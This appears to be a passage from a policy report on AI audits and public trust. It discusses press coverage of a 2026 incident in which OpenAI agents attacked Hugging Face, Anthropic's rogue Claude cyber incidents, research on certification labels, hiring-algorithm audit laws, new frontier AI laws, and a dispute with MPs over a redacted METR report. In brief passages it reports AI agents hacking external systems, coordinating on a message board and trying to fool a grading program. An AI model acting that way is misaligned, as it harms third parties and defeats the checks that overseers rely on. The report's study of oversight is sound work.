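Press coverage focused on the scale of the incidents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the incident was much larger than people had believed. It gave the correct number of agents but spread the attack over six days, whereas in METR's timeline it started on 11 July and ended by the 13th. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported in *Fortune* what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. OpenAI had published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day as METR's findings, but releasing both evidently didn't end the demand for more disclosure.

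Coverage of Anthropic's correction was similar. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* led with the new break-in, though it also reported the company's concern about Mythos 5. Someone who read only the headline would not learn that Anthropic had withdrawn a reassuring explanation.

Nobody seems to have measured whether either report changed trust in METR, OpenAI or Anthropic. Experiments on vaccine announcements suggest that Anthropic's promise in July to update its account would have limited the damage to trust when the account proved wrong. But the promise was one sentence in a long post, and few people who heard about the incidents probably read it.

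### Do audits and labels change trust?

There seems to be no published experiment in which members of the public read a frontier model audit. The closest evidence concerns certification labels, which show users at a glance that an AI product has met some standard.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a sample of 302 that resembled the census population. The survey compared trust in AI systems with and without a certification label, in low-stakes and high-stakes uses. The label significantly increased both trust and willingness to use the AI, with a stronger effect when the stakes were high.

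Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but would do less to ease worries about how well the system works. This is a problem for frontier audits, which mostly concern what a model can do and how it behaves. Being willing to use a product is also very different from accepting an oversight body's right to approve it.

*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment with a weaker effect. Seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. An unknown auditor may therefore gain little from issuing a seal, and METR is probably unknown to most of the public.

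Neither experiment tested whether people can tell a strong audit from a weak one. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a system's real qualities and for people's impression of them. Label experiments measure the impression. To find out whether the resulting trust is warranted, researchers would also have to vary what the auditor did and see whether trust changed with it.

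A strong audit could justify much more trust than a weak one. Suppose that 80 of 100 AI products are safe and 20 are dangerous, and that auditors always pass the safe ones. A strong audit catches 18 of the dangerous products, so 82 products get the label and 98 percent of those are safe. A weak audit catches four, so 96 products get the label and 83 percent are safe. Before seeing a label, people should be 80 percent confident that a product is safe. The strong label should raise that by 18 percentage points and the weak one by three. If the labels look alike and both raise confidence to 90 percent, people will trust the weakly audited products too much and the strongly audited ones too little.

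A weak label may also appeal most to companies with something to hide. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) studied TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, and found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The certifier's standards were apparently lax enough for untrustworthy sites to qualify, and those sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

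People can probably use simple cues, such as who issued a label, but few would probably notice the difference between an auditor who read a company's risk report and one who worked inside the company for two months. Similarly, in the Swedish experiments on open government, people's impression of openness depended more on what an outside source said than on how open the process was. Printing an assurance level next to the auditor's name might help, as energy ratings help people who know nothing about refrigerators, but this would need testing.

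### New York's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's experience shows that companies may publish few audits even when a law requires them to. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. Employers who use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

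The main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. An employer can keep using software with a low ratio, because the law requires only disclosure.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so they could find a posted audit for fewer than 5 percent of the employers.

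The other 95 percent didn't necessarily break the law. The law applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does. If an applicant finds no audit, the employer may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have concluded that its software doesn't count. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, since publishing a ratio of 0.6 could lead to a discrimination lawsuit.

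Official reviews disagreed about how common violations were. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had relied largely on complaints and received only two in about two years. Its low count was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about software they were never told about.

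No one appears to have measured how this affected public opinion of the law or the city. Someone who learned of the comptroller's findings could reasonably trust the department less, though the findings themselves came from an audit of the department's oversight.

### What the newer laws require

The newer laws on frontier AI are mostly about what companies publish about themselves.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency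 Services, normally within 15 days, and the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident to the state. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies and publish annual reports.

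The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, although companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send detailed reports on their riskiest models to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The code goes further than the American laws by generally expecting outside testing of these models, except when a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

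These laws should avoid one weakness of Local Law 144, because a missing report will be obvious. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, and it is fairly easy to check whether the company has $500 million in revenue. A thin report will be harder to challenge. Most of the detail about incidents also goes to officials, so citizens will know only what a company chose to summarise and will have to trust the state to act on the rest.

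### Who reads audits?

Few members of the public will read a long report on how AI agents tried to fool a grading program. Published audits can still affect legitimacy, because journalists, experts and legislators read them, and other people form opinions from what those readers say.

British MPs provide the clearest example. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked the government on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. Her letter mentioned the agents' message board but not METR, so she may have relied on press reports or OpenAI's own account. Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions for the companies, including whether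 the law should require safety testing before release.

On 27 November, three weeks after METR published its assessment of AI's role in Anthropic's research, the same committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment's redactions. METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that the use of AI caused most of the acceleration. Readers couldn't see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

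Anthropic declined to give the MPs the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that the withheld information could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. Her concern is serious because METR's findings are about AI progress speeding up, and publishing the methods could speed it up further.

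Byrne replied the same day that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

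Expert readers also want more than an auditor's verdict. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is too immature for auditors to just certify that a company is safe. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. If she is right, redactions do more harm in AI audits than in financial audits, because accountants largely agree on how to read a balance sheet.

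Giving the committee a confidential copy would partly solve the problem. The public still couldn't read the evidence, but MPs with no stake in Anthropic or METR could take expert advice on it and say whether it supports the conclusions.
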